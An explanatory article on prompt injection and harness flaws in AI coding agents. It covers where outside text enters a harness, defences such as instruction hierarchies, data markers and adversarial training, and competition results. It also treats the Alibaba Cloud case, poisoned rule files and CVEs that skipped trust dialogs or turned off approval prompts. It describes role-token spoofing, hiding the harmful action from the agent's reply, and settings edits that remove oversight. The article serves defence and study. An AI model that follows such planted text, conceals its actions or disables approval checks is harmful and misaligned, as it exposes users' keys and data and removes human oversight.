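# Prompt injection and tool-use vulnerabilities in AI agent harnesses

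## What an agent harness does and where injected text enters it

An agent harness is the program that turns a language model's replies into actions. The model only produces text, so when it needs to open a file, install a package or fetch a web page, the harness reads its reply, carries out the requested action and sends back the result. This repeats until the work ends. Harnesses for programming include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the agent modes of GitHub Copilot and Cursor. In its glossary, Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

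In a prompt injection attack, an attacker gets text into the model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, when most applications could only reply with text. An agent with a command line can also delete files, send data to a stranger or change its own settings, so the damage an injection can do depends largely on what the harness lets the model access.

### One turn of a coding agent

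Suppose a developer clones a public project (copies its whole folder from a code-hosting site) and tells her agent, "Set this up so that the tests run." Bolin, who works on Codex CLI at OpenAI, describes what happens next inside that tool in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code.

The harness first assembles the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. Codex includes the vendor's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder, then adds the developer's sentence at the end. Items in the prompt have roles that indicate how much weight their content should have. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The provider's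 server then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates its reply from them.

That reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something. Here the model asks to read the README, the file that explains how to use the project. The call goes to the permission layer, which consists of the rules, modes and checks that decide whether the harness runs a call, refuses it or asks a person to decide. If the rules allow reads inside the project, the harness reads the file, appends its contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.

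The README lists a command that installs the other packages the project needs. The model requests that command, and this time the harness asks the developer for approval. She accepts, and the command runs inside a sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine places on the files, processes and network a command can reach. One package fails to install. The model requests a web search for the error message, then a page about the error, then a corrected command, and finally a test run. The tests pass, the model writes a closing message, and control returns to the developer.

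Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged. Codex does this to save money, because the provider can reuse computation from the earlier request. This matters for security because the README's text is still in the input thirty steps later, when the model picks an unrelated command. One turn can hold hundreds of tool calls, and the next turn starts from the same history. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but a planted instruction could remain in that version.

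### Where other people's text comes in

The developer typed one sentence, but by the end of the turn most of the text in the model's context came from people she has never met.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) identifies six points where outside material enters a harness and calls them trust boundaries. One is the model's own output, which he treats as untrusted, so the permission layer decides whether to allow what a reply requests. The other five carry text that someone other than the user can write.

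| Boundary | In the cloned project | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and web content | Messages from the installer; the page about the error | Package authors; anyone who can publish or comment on a page |
| Project files | The README, code comments, instruction files for agents | The project's owners and contributors, or whoever sent the folder |
| Extensions | A tool server, skill or hook that comes with the folder or that the developer installed earlier | The extension's publisher |
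| Other agents' text | A summary from a helper agent that read the documentation | The helper, and indirectly whoever wrote what it read |
| Start of an unattended run | The same job, started by a schedule or by a new issue report | Whoever can open an issue or edit the scheduled prompt |

Joshi drew the map alone, mainly from building Crewroom, his own private desktop harness. He added what he recalled from testing ten other harnesses by hand, without a record of versions or dates. He also scored Crewroom against his own 30-item checklist; it met 11 items, failed 14, and was not tested on 5. The map is therefore a decent guide to where to look but poor evidence of how often harnesses in general fail at each point. It agrees well with the delivery routes that Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, collected from published attacks, including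 code comments, issue reports, project documentation, web pages and tool descriptions.

An agent can be extended with tool servers, skills and hooks. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its tool descriptions go into the prompt before the model has called any of the tools, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task, and the instructions become model input. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool call, without involving the model. Because a cloned folder can contain any of these extensions, some harnesses leave them inactive until the user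 declares the folder trusted.

In an unattended run, nobody is present to answer approval requests. If a schedule starts the set-up job every night, an approval request would wait forever, as Joshi observes, so the harness has to either refuse any action that needs approval or allow it in advance. The text that starts the run may also come from a stranger, for example when an automation launches the agent on each new issue report.

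Most of this requires no special access. The weakest attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's threat model can open issues, propose changes, comment in code and publish web pages, but cannot access private repositories. Such an attacker can still plant text in web content and in many project files.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the person typing is the attacker, such as a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to ignore its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for its user, and the user is usually the victim. A developer has little reason to attack an agent on her own machine, so indirect injection is the main worry for coding agents.

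Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was also the one prompting the model. The team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications built on GPT-4. Text on a web page could steer Bing Chat through its browser sidebar even when human visitors could not see the text. For code completion, the paper names code imported from public repositories as a route, which is similar to the case of the developer with her cloned project. The demonstrations are qualitative and concern systems of early 2023, so they establish that the route exists but not how often current agents follow such text.

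The same paper describes a case that fits neither definition neatly. An attacker puts instructions into text on a website, and a user copies the text and pastes it into the chat. A developer takes this risk when she pastes a suggested fix from a forum into her agent. A stranger wrote the text, but it arrives in her message with her authority, and a harness that classifies text by the channel it came through will attribute it to her.

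### One stream of tokens

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a poorly written application passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

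David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model takes in everything as one sequence and predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval, and the model receives it in the same form as the recruiter's instruction.

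The roles in Codex's prompt indicate where each piece of text came from, and training can make a model heed them most of the time. But a role is one more input to the prediction, and text in a file can still influence the next command. The same limitation applies to a fence, Joshi's term for a marker around outside text that labels it as data. He writes that a model may follow the fenced text anyway, and he leaves open whether fences change behaviour under attack at all. David C is somewhat more hopeful about marking, and cites work at Microsoft which found that it makes injection harder.

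David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks they cannot fully fix a language model. He therefore advises them to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to put the limits in ordinary code outside the model.

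David C's argument shows that there is no guarantee a model will resist planted text, but it doesn't establish how often a model will fail. A model could resist nearly all planted text without contradicting the argument. Whether that is good enough would depend on what the agent could access when it failed.

### A persuaded model and a faulty harness

News reports use "prompt injection" for two failures that need different fixes. In one, planted text leads the model to request something harmful. In the other, the harness runs or discloses something regardless of how the model interprets the text.

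In one version of the cloned project, a passage in the README leads the model to request a command that sends the developer's login keys to a stranger. The permission layer allows the command, and every part of the harness works as intended. In another version, the folder contains a hook, which the harness runs as soon as the developer opens the folder, before the model receives any text. A model that ignored every planted instruction would have prevented the first attack but not the second. Asking whether such a model would have prevented an attack sorts most reported attacks fairly quickly.

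Many harnesses run some commands without asking the user because a checker classifies them as harmless. Joshi describes a harness fault in which the checker and the shell, the program that executes typed commands, split the same line into words differently, so the checker could approve a line as harmless that the shell would run as a different command. He also warns that asking a version-control tool, which tracks changes to code, for a project's status appears only to read data, but can start a program of an attacker's choosing if the attacker prepared the folder. A model may well request the status of a newly cloned project while setting it up, without any persuasion.

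These failures can also combine. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53773. Text in an issue report or a code comment could cause the model to edit a settings file, which turned off approval requests for every later tool call. The harness allowed the edit because Copilot could write to its own configuration by default and its makers had not treated that setting as sensitive. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025 by requiring an explicit action from the user before automatic approval takes effect. The patch blocked this attack but did not make the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

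The practical difference is roughly that a vendor can patch a harness flaw and test the patch, whereas persuasion of the model can become rarer, or less harmful when it succeeds, but no release eliminates it. Researchers can also separate the two by experiment, for instance by running one model in several harnesses.

### Trust calibration, and what "zero-day" means

Trust calibration means deciding how much to rely on a source or safeguard based on how likely it is to be wrong or hostile, and how much harm would follow if it were. It applies to both the model and the person.

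How much weight a model should give a piece of text depends on the action being considered as well as the source. The README is good evidence of how to install the project, and a model that ignored it could hardly do the job, but it gives the model no authority to read the developer's keys. A single trust score for each file would not capture this difference.

Users have to decide how far to rely on the harness's approval requests, its sandbox and its reports of what happened. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. A developer who knows only that the sandbox is on will rely on it too much. Status messages can also mislead, even when no attacker is involved. In three out of three trials, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom after 4 seconds, and the harness immediately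 reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion. Greshake and colleagues worried that users would rely too much on the model's confident tone, and suggested that they might trust a search assistant's manipulated answer more than a phishing email.

How far to rely on a harness also depends on whether its known flaws have fixes, which the term "zero-day" can obscure. A zero-day is a flaw that had no fix from the vendor when someone found or disclosed it. In general news, the word suggests that criminals are exploiting the flaw now. Researchers who find a flaw in an agent often report it to the vendor privately and publish after it is fixed. They may still correctly call it a zero-day, although users who have installed the update no longer have the flaw. At other times, the vendor declines to treat the report as a vulnerability, or the researchers publish before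 a fix is ready, so the flaw is still open when the news appears. The affected version and the date of the fix distinguish these situations, but whether anyone has used the flaw against a real victim requires separate evidence.

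## How models weigh text returned by tools

When a harness adds a file, a web page or an error message to the prompt, the model should use the information without following instructions from third parties. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates a defence by three rates: how often the agent carries out the attacker's task, how often it finishes the user's task during an attack, and how often it finishes the user's task without one.

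Developers mostly rely on four methods. They assign roles to messages and put markers around outside text, which changes what the model receives. They also train the model on an order of authority and on attacks, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

Special tokens at the start of each message mark its role, and the model treats tool messages differently from user messages only to the extent that it learned to in training.

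In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by their source and puts tool output lowest. The training examples contain conflicting messages of different rank, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary and a web page tells the agent to forward the user's mail, a model trained this way should write the summary and not forward the mail.

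The result is a strong tendency that a persistent attacker can overcome. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, already has this training. He et al. tested it with an automated attacker that could try up to 248 versions of its planted text per task, and the attacker succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks.

Attackers can also imitate the tokens that mark roles. In an attack called ChatInject, part of a tool's output copies the format of a new message, so text from a web page can look like a higher-ranking message. He et al. tested the attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with no added defence. The model carried out the attacker's task in 46% of 420 attacked tasks, compared with 25% when the planted text simply told it to ignore its earlier instructions.

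Ranking sources by authority also leaves ordinary cases undecided. If a user asks for a project to be set up and its README recommends an extra package, the two don't conflict, so the model can't decide whether to install the package just by ranking the user above the README. Some models reject an install hint in an error message but accept one in a project file.

### Telling the model that outside text is data

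A harness can mark outside text as data, as Joshi's fences do, without changing the model's weights, so it can apply this defence to any model. In the tests by He and colleagues, a version called Spotlighting reduced the success rate of the plain override on Qwen3-4B from 25% to 17%. It barely reduced ChatInject's success rate (from 46.2% to 45.7%), probably because text that imitates message boundaries can also imitate the end of the marked region. Repeating the user's request after each tool output worked better. Across five attacks, the average success rate was 33% with no defence, 29% with Spotlighting and 17% with the repeated request.

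A harness can also state the rule in words. Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, gives injection results with and without a short policy in the developer message in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Under the policy, tool output may supply values for the next step of the user's task, such as a file path, but not new actions, targets or data transfers.

Reflection ran the test in its own harness, Mirror, on two sets of tasks adapted from public benchmarks. In each episode, one tool output contained a message written as if it came from the user, asking the agent to complete another job first. Every message used the same wording template, and the attacker had one attempt per episode. The first set had 949 episodes and the second had 560. The attack success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completed the attacker's goal.

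| Model | First set, no policy | First set, policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The one-paragraph policy barely reduced the share of tasks Beam finished. With no attack, Beam finished 86.6% of the first set's tasks with the policy and 87.6% without it. However, the attack results cover only a single message. Zero successes in 560 episodes is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5% for that message, and it does not limit the possible rate for other messages. Muse Glimmer's results also show that the same wording can do much better in one set of tasks than in another. Reflection writes that the results do not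 measure robustness to attackers who adapt their text to the model or the policy.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers train the model on injections until it ignores them. They usually generate these injections with an automated attacker, often a second language model that is rewarded whenever its planted text works, and keep the successful ones for training.

One way to do this is supervised fine-tuning. The developer records what the agent does on a clean version of a task, then trains it to take the same steps when the tool output contains an injection. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the agent works through the attacked task itself and receives a score at the end. He and colleagues write the score as

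*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*),

where *U* is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. Only an agent that does the first without the second earns a point.

Both methods can make an agent worse at its job. Fine-tuning on recorded runs gives the agent no feedback once it departs from the recording. Reinforcement learning gives a score of zero both to an agent that obeyed the attacker and to one that ignored the attacker but gave up halfway, although the two need opposite corrections. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model, finished 40% of clean tasks before training. Depending on the attacks used, it finished 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning and 15% to 16% after fine-tuning.

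Adversarial training also depends on which attacks the developer collects. He and colleagues found that collecting more doesn't always help. They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, 1,783 and 1,671. The team trained each model on each collection by both methods, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The table shows how many of those 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke.

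| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But in two of those, the difference is only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the top row. The 40 tasks were also hard cases. The team chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

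The last column shows that a large collection of injections can still produce a strong defence. PIPETTE, the team's own generator, produced the largest collections (8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-3.1-8B) and the best defence in every row. It earns extra reward when a successful attack redirects the agent in a way that earlier attacks did not. RL-Hammer and PISmith also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

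He and colleagues tried to measure this repetition. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, an algorithm reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies, and another language model rated how well the list explained ChatInject attacks that the generators had not seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's list for Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Nobody has compared these ratings with human judgement. Narrow coverage seems a plausible explanation for the weaker defences, but it still needs a larger test, and the team doesn't claim it is the only cause.

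The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves something the user asked for. Reflection's policy makes nearly the same distinction, but it is written in the prompt instead of trained into the weights. With PIPETTE's checks and a reward that scores individual tokens, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of clean tasks, up from 62% before any training.

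### Attackers who adapt

Reflection's fixed message is a static attack, which the attacker writes in advance and uses once. An adaptive attacker either designs the text with knowledge of the defence or watches the agent and revises the text after each failure. Results on static attacks are weak evidence of how a model will handle adaptive ones. On static attacks, the two small PIPETTE-trained models carried out the attacker's task less than 0.5% of the time on average. He et al. then used an automated search that generated new versions of the attack from earlier ones, with up to 248 versions for each of the 40 tasks. They counted the attack as successful on a task if any version worked.

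| Model | As released | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested beyond its built-in hierarchy | 10.0% |

Training clearly helps, but attacks on GPT-OSS-20B still succeeded in one task in ten. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and the team expects that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. PIPETTE's developers ran these tests themselves, so a group with no stake in the method would be a better judge of it, preferably using human attackers.

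### A public competition

Human attackers have tested other models on a large scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants shared a $40,000 prize pool. Excluding duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

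Gray Swan wrote 41 scenarios: 18 involving ordinary tools, 15 involving code and 8 involving operating a screen. Each began with a harmless request and a partly finished conversation, and the participant filled a gap in one outside source, such as a code comment or an email. The harmful action always resembled the agent's current work. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might insert a backdoor instead, and an email assistant might mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

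In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the attack hidden. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model graded the agent's final reply, including whether it gave any sign of the injection or the harmful action. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the grader. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read the final reply and rarely inspect the log of tool calls.

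The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because an attack that caused the harm but left a trace in the reply usually counted as a failure. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 16%. Coding scenarios had the lowest overall success rate, 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for other tool use. The organisers suspect that their coding conversations, which came from real sessions, looked more like the models' safety training.

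Participants saw the whole conversation before writing, knew the exact tool call they had to cause, and could watch the result and try again. Someone who plants text in a public repository usually can't do any of this. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally apply to requests, and disabled extended reasoning in most models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The term is a bit too strong, because participants could not spread an attack over several turns and had only three weeks, while a determined attacker may have longer.

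Employees of several competing developers co-wrote the paper. Anthropic, whose models had some of the lowest rates, proposed the competition and commented on its design. Participants did not see the models' names, which removed one source of bias. The models all date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current releases.

Dziemian and colleagues next ran 2,679 successful attacks once each on every model. 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, was vulnerable to 16%, compared with 45% for its predecessor. Attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The team infers that attacks on strong models exploit something common to the way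 language models follow instructions. This is still a hypothesis, because there were only 44 such attacks and participants could reuse ideas from one model on another.

Attacks using one template, which described the agent as being inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded 63 times across 21 scenarios and nine models. Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist injection, mostly on templated or hand-written attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models that were generally less robust. They conclude that deployed agents also need limits in the surrounding system, including designs that isolate untrusted text from decisions about what to do.

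### From one attempt to many

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Ten attempts give about 5%, and a thousand give more than 99%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Participants never beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score. If those 24 were immune, the other 13 were equally vulnerable, and participants divided their attempts evenly among all 37, each attempt would have about a 1.4% chance of success in the vulnerable scenarios and none in the rest. Then 200 attempts on a scenario picked at random would have about a 33% chance of at least one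 success. The formula is too pessimistic for someone who doesn't know which kind of target the attacker has, because it averages hard and easy targets into a single rate.

An attacker who has already found a working text needs far fewer attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so the chance of success for such a text is nearer 50% than 0.5%. Attackers also learn from failures, and a few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. If 200 developers clone the same poisoned folder and run the same agent, the attack will probably affect either many of them or hardly any, depending on whether the text works on that model.

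The often repeated claim that prompt injection succeeds "over 85%" of the time also confuses attempts with targets. It comes from a review by Maloyan and Namiot, which concludes that success rates exceed 85% against leading defences when attackers adapt. The figure summarises other groups' experiments, which differ in their models, tasks and number of tries. In tests of adaptive attacks, a success often means that one of many versions of an attack eventually worked, as it did against GPT-OSS-20B in 37 of 40 tasks, so the figure does not mean that 85% of planted sentences work.

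The 85% figure also isn't constant. The search by He and colleagues broke 30% of tasks on a model with SecOPD and 5% with PIPETTE, though the attacker was weak. The claim is a useful warning about defences tested only on fixed attacks. In support of that warning, Dziemian and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks defeated defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

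### Where in a task the text arrives

An injection can only work if the agent reads it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) put an injection in the output of one of the first five tool calls and ran GPT-4o-mini through 20 short tasks for each position. The attack succeeded in 60% of trials at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and none at the fourth or fifth.

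Every task needed only three tools, and with the injection at the second call or later, the agent finished without reaching it in 13 to 19 of the 20 trials at each position. In the trials where the agent read the injection, it followed it in 12 of 18 at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second, 2 of 7 at the third, and none of 5 at the last two combined. The rate may decline at later calls, but these numbers are too small to establish that models become more resistant as they work.

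Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool output would have stopped two-thirds of the successful injections. That holds for these tasks, but a coding agent's turn can be far longer, and an attacker who can choose where to plant text will choose something the agent has to open. The first output therefore deserves no more trust or suspicion than later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injection at any position, partly because it ignored the text and partly because it often called fewer tools.

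The wording may matter about as much as the position. At the first call, a plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, and text that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15. Rashidi compared each wording only with the original, which succeeded in 12, and found no significant difference, but the difference between 5 and 15 would be statistically significant by the usual test.

### Instructions from a legitimate service

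Injected text can come from a service provider as well as from someone posing as a user or hiding text in a page. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, admitted that its own service had sent instructions to customers' agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer had been querying his account through the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some calls began returning errors that contained a long block of English text addressed to an AI agent. In it, the company asked for information it didn't need to answer a cloud query: the computer's login name, the email address in the developer's Git settings, the public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, operating instructions and list of permitted tools.

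The developer sent nothing and looked for the source. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and he found nothing on his computer that could have altered the traffic. The text also appeared when he used a different program, as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the tool's version as 3.3.4 and adds that changing the version number in that string restored normal responses. These checks come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

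Alibaba Cloud said a high rate of calls had triggered a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and it wanted the details only for security purposes. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts. The developer found that a single request could produce the text, which doesn't fully fit the company's explanation, though his earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

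A harness that ranked sources by reputation would have trusted this response, since it came from the right company over an authenticated connection. An agent following Reflection's policy, or the second of PIPETTE's checks, should have refused it because the user had asked for cloud records and never asked to send his working instructions to anyone. If the same service had returned an ordinary error message prompting the user to log in again, the agent would have been right to pass it on.

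## Project files and add-ons that take effect at startup

When a developer opens a project folder, the harness checks fixed locations for files meant for it and may act on them before she types a request. These files can therefore take effect sooner than text in a tool output, which does nothing until the model reads it and requests an action. Add-ons that the developer installed months earlier also load when she opens the folder.

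### What a harness loads from a folder

Instruction files, which Cursor calls rules, contain standing advice for the model, such as how to name files or run the tests. Settings files configure the harness, for example by specifying which tool calls it may run without the user's approval. Hook and tool-server definitions specify the commands and programs that the harness should start.

| File | What the harness does with it | What must still happen before it causes harm |
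|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Adds the text to the prompt | The model follows the text, and the permission layer allows the resulting tool call |
| Settings file | Changes its own rules or connections | Depends on the setting |
| Hook definition | Runs the command when the event occurs | The event occurs |
| Tool-server definition | Starts the program and adds its tool descriptions to the prompt | Nothing, once the program is running |

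An instruction file can act only by influencing the model, so a model that resists injection and a strict permission layer both reduce the risk. Neither stops a hook or a tool server that the harness starts itself. The risk from a settings file depends on the setting. One setting may approve a tool call in advance, which removes the approval request, but the model must still make the call. Another may approve the folder's own tool servers, so the same untrusted author supplies both the program and the permission to run it.

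### Rule files as an early test case

A hostile instruction file has an advantage over a hostile web page because the user wants the model to obey instruction files. A model that follows one is treating the file as instructions, which is how the harness presents it, rather than confusing data with commands. The mistake happened earlier, when someone copied the file from a stranger.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They took rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a small public project of the same type. Then they added an instruction to run a harmful command and gave the editor an ordinary coding job. They prepared 314 such instructions, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The commands came from an existing library that security teams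 use to test whether their software detects attacks. The researchers removed openly hostile words from the commands' descriptions and put every command into the same template.

The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the editor ran the planted command, ranged from 41% to 84% across the editors and models. Liu and colleagues let the editors run terminal commands without asking for approval, which they argue is how many developers work. A developer who reads each command before approving it would face a lower risk, though probably not zero.

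The models included Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer releases have replaced, and the attack was static because it used a single template. These rates are also hard to compare with the 2.5% that Dziemian and colleagues found for coding scenarios. Their competition used different models and a source with less authority, and it usually required the attacker to leave no trace in the agent's reply. The older study is good evidence that developers should review a borrowed rule file as carefully as borrowed code, but it is limited evidence of how often a current agent would obey a malicious one.

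### Flaws that take effect before the trust question

A harness may ask whether the user trusts a folder, but this gives no protection if the folder's contents have already taken effect. Anthropic has fixed several such flaws in Claude Code. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, lists three of them.

| Flaw | What a hostile folder could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start its own tool servers before the trust dialog appeared | Version 1.0.111 (October 2025) waits until after the dialog |
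| CVE-2026-21852 | Redirect Claude Code's requests to the model to an attacker's address | Version 2.0.65 (January 2026) no longer accepts this setting from project files |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Use a setting that turns off approval requests to skip the trust dialog | Version 2.1.53 (March 2026) no longer applies the setting silently |

All three depended on the assumption that a settings file inside the project reflects the user's wishes. With CVE-2026-21852, the redirected requests could also give the attacker the secret token that identifies the user's account, so the attack could do damage without running a command. Adversa AI describes the fix for CVE-2026-33068 in two ways. In one table, Claude Code blocks the setting from project files, and in another, it shows a red warning with exit preselected. Either way, the folder can no longer make the change on its own.

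Liu and colleagues mention two other cases in which commands could run before a startup trust dialog appeared, CVE-2025-62222 in Copilot and CVE-2025-65099 in Claude Code.

### What people agree to when they trust a folder

In TrustFall, Adversa AI tested four command-line agents, using version 2.1.129 of Claude Code for its detailed analysis. The main finding was that in all four, a tool server defined and approved in the folder's own files could start as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. "Trust" was the preselected answer, so pressing Enter once was enough.

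| Agent | Dialog mentions tool servers | Dialog lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

The server ran outside any sandbox, with all the user's permissions. It could read her login keys and the source code of her other projects without the model requesting anything. The tool-server definition can hold the whole program, so a hostile folder doesn't need a suspicious script, and a reviewer who checks only the project's scripts would miss the program.

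Claude Code's dialog disclosed more before version 2.1. It warned users that a project's tool-server file could execute code, and it let them trust the folder with tool servers disabled. The newer dialog asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and adds that Claude will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Adversa AI objects to the word "here" because a tool server can reach files far outside the folder.

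Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Under its threat model, a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's entire configuration, so code violates the boundary only if it runs before she accepts, as in CVE-2025-59536. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there but argues that the user can't give informed consent to programs the dialog never mentions. It tested the other three agents only after this reply. By then it regarded the behaviour as an industry convention and didn't think reporting it to individual vendors was the right response, so it presents no position from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

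Anthropic has a good case for its boundary, because working on almost any software project means running the project's code. The installer and the tests can execute anything, so a developer who sets up a hostile project by hand can have her keys stolen without using an agent. But she may open a folder to find out whether it is safe, for instance by asking the agent to review the code. The trust question comes before that review, when she knows least about the project. If she thinks she is agreeing to let the model read some files, her answer is little evidence of whether she would let an unknown program run outside a sandbox.

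Listing the servers, as Gemini CLI does, only partly helps, because the attacker chooses the names and can give a hostile server the name of an ordinary formatting tool. The user would also need to see the command and be able to judge it. TrustFall did not study how people respond to the four dialogs, so it doesn't establish how many would notice a warning.

Claude Code shows the separate red warning when a project tries to turn off approval requests, but not when a project approves its own tool servers. Adversa AI considers the tool-server setting more dangerous because a tool server runs without any request from the model. Anthropic replied that the settings affect different surfaces, and that the extra warning on one does not mean the other lacks a boundary.

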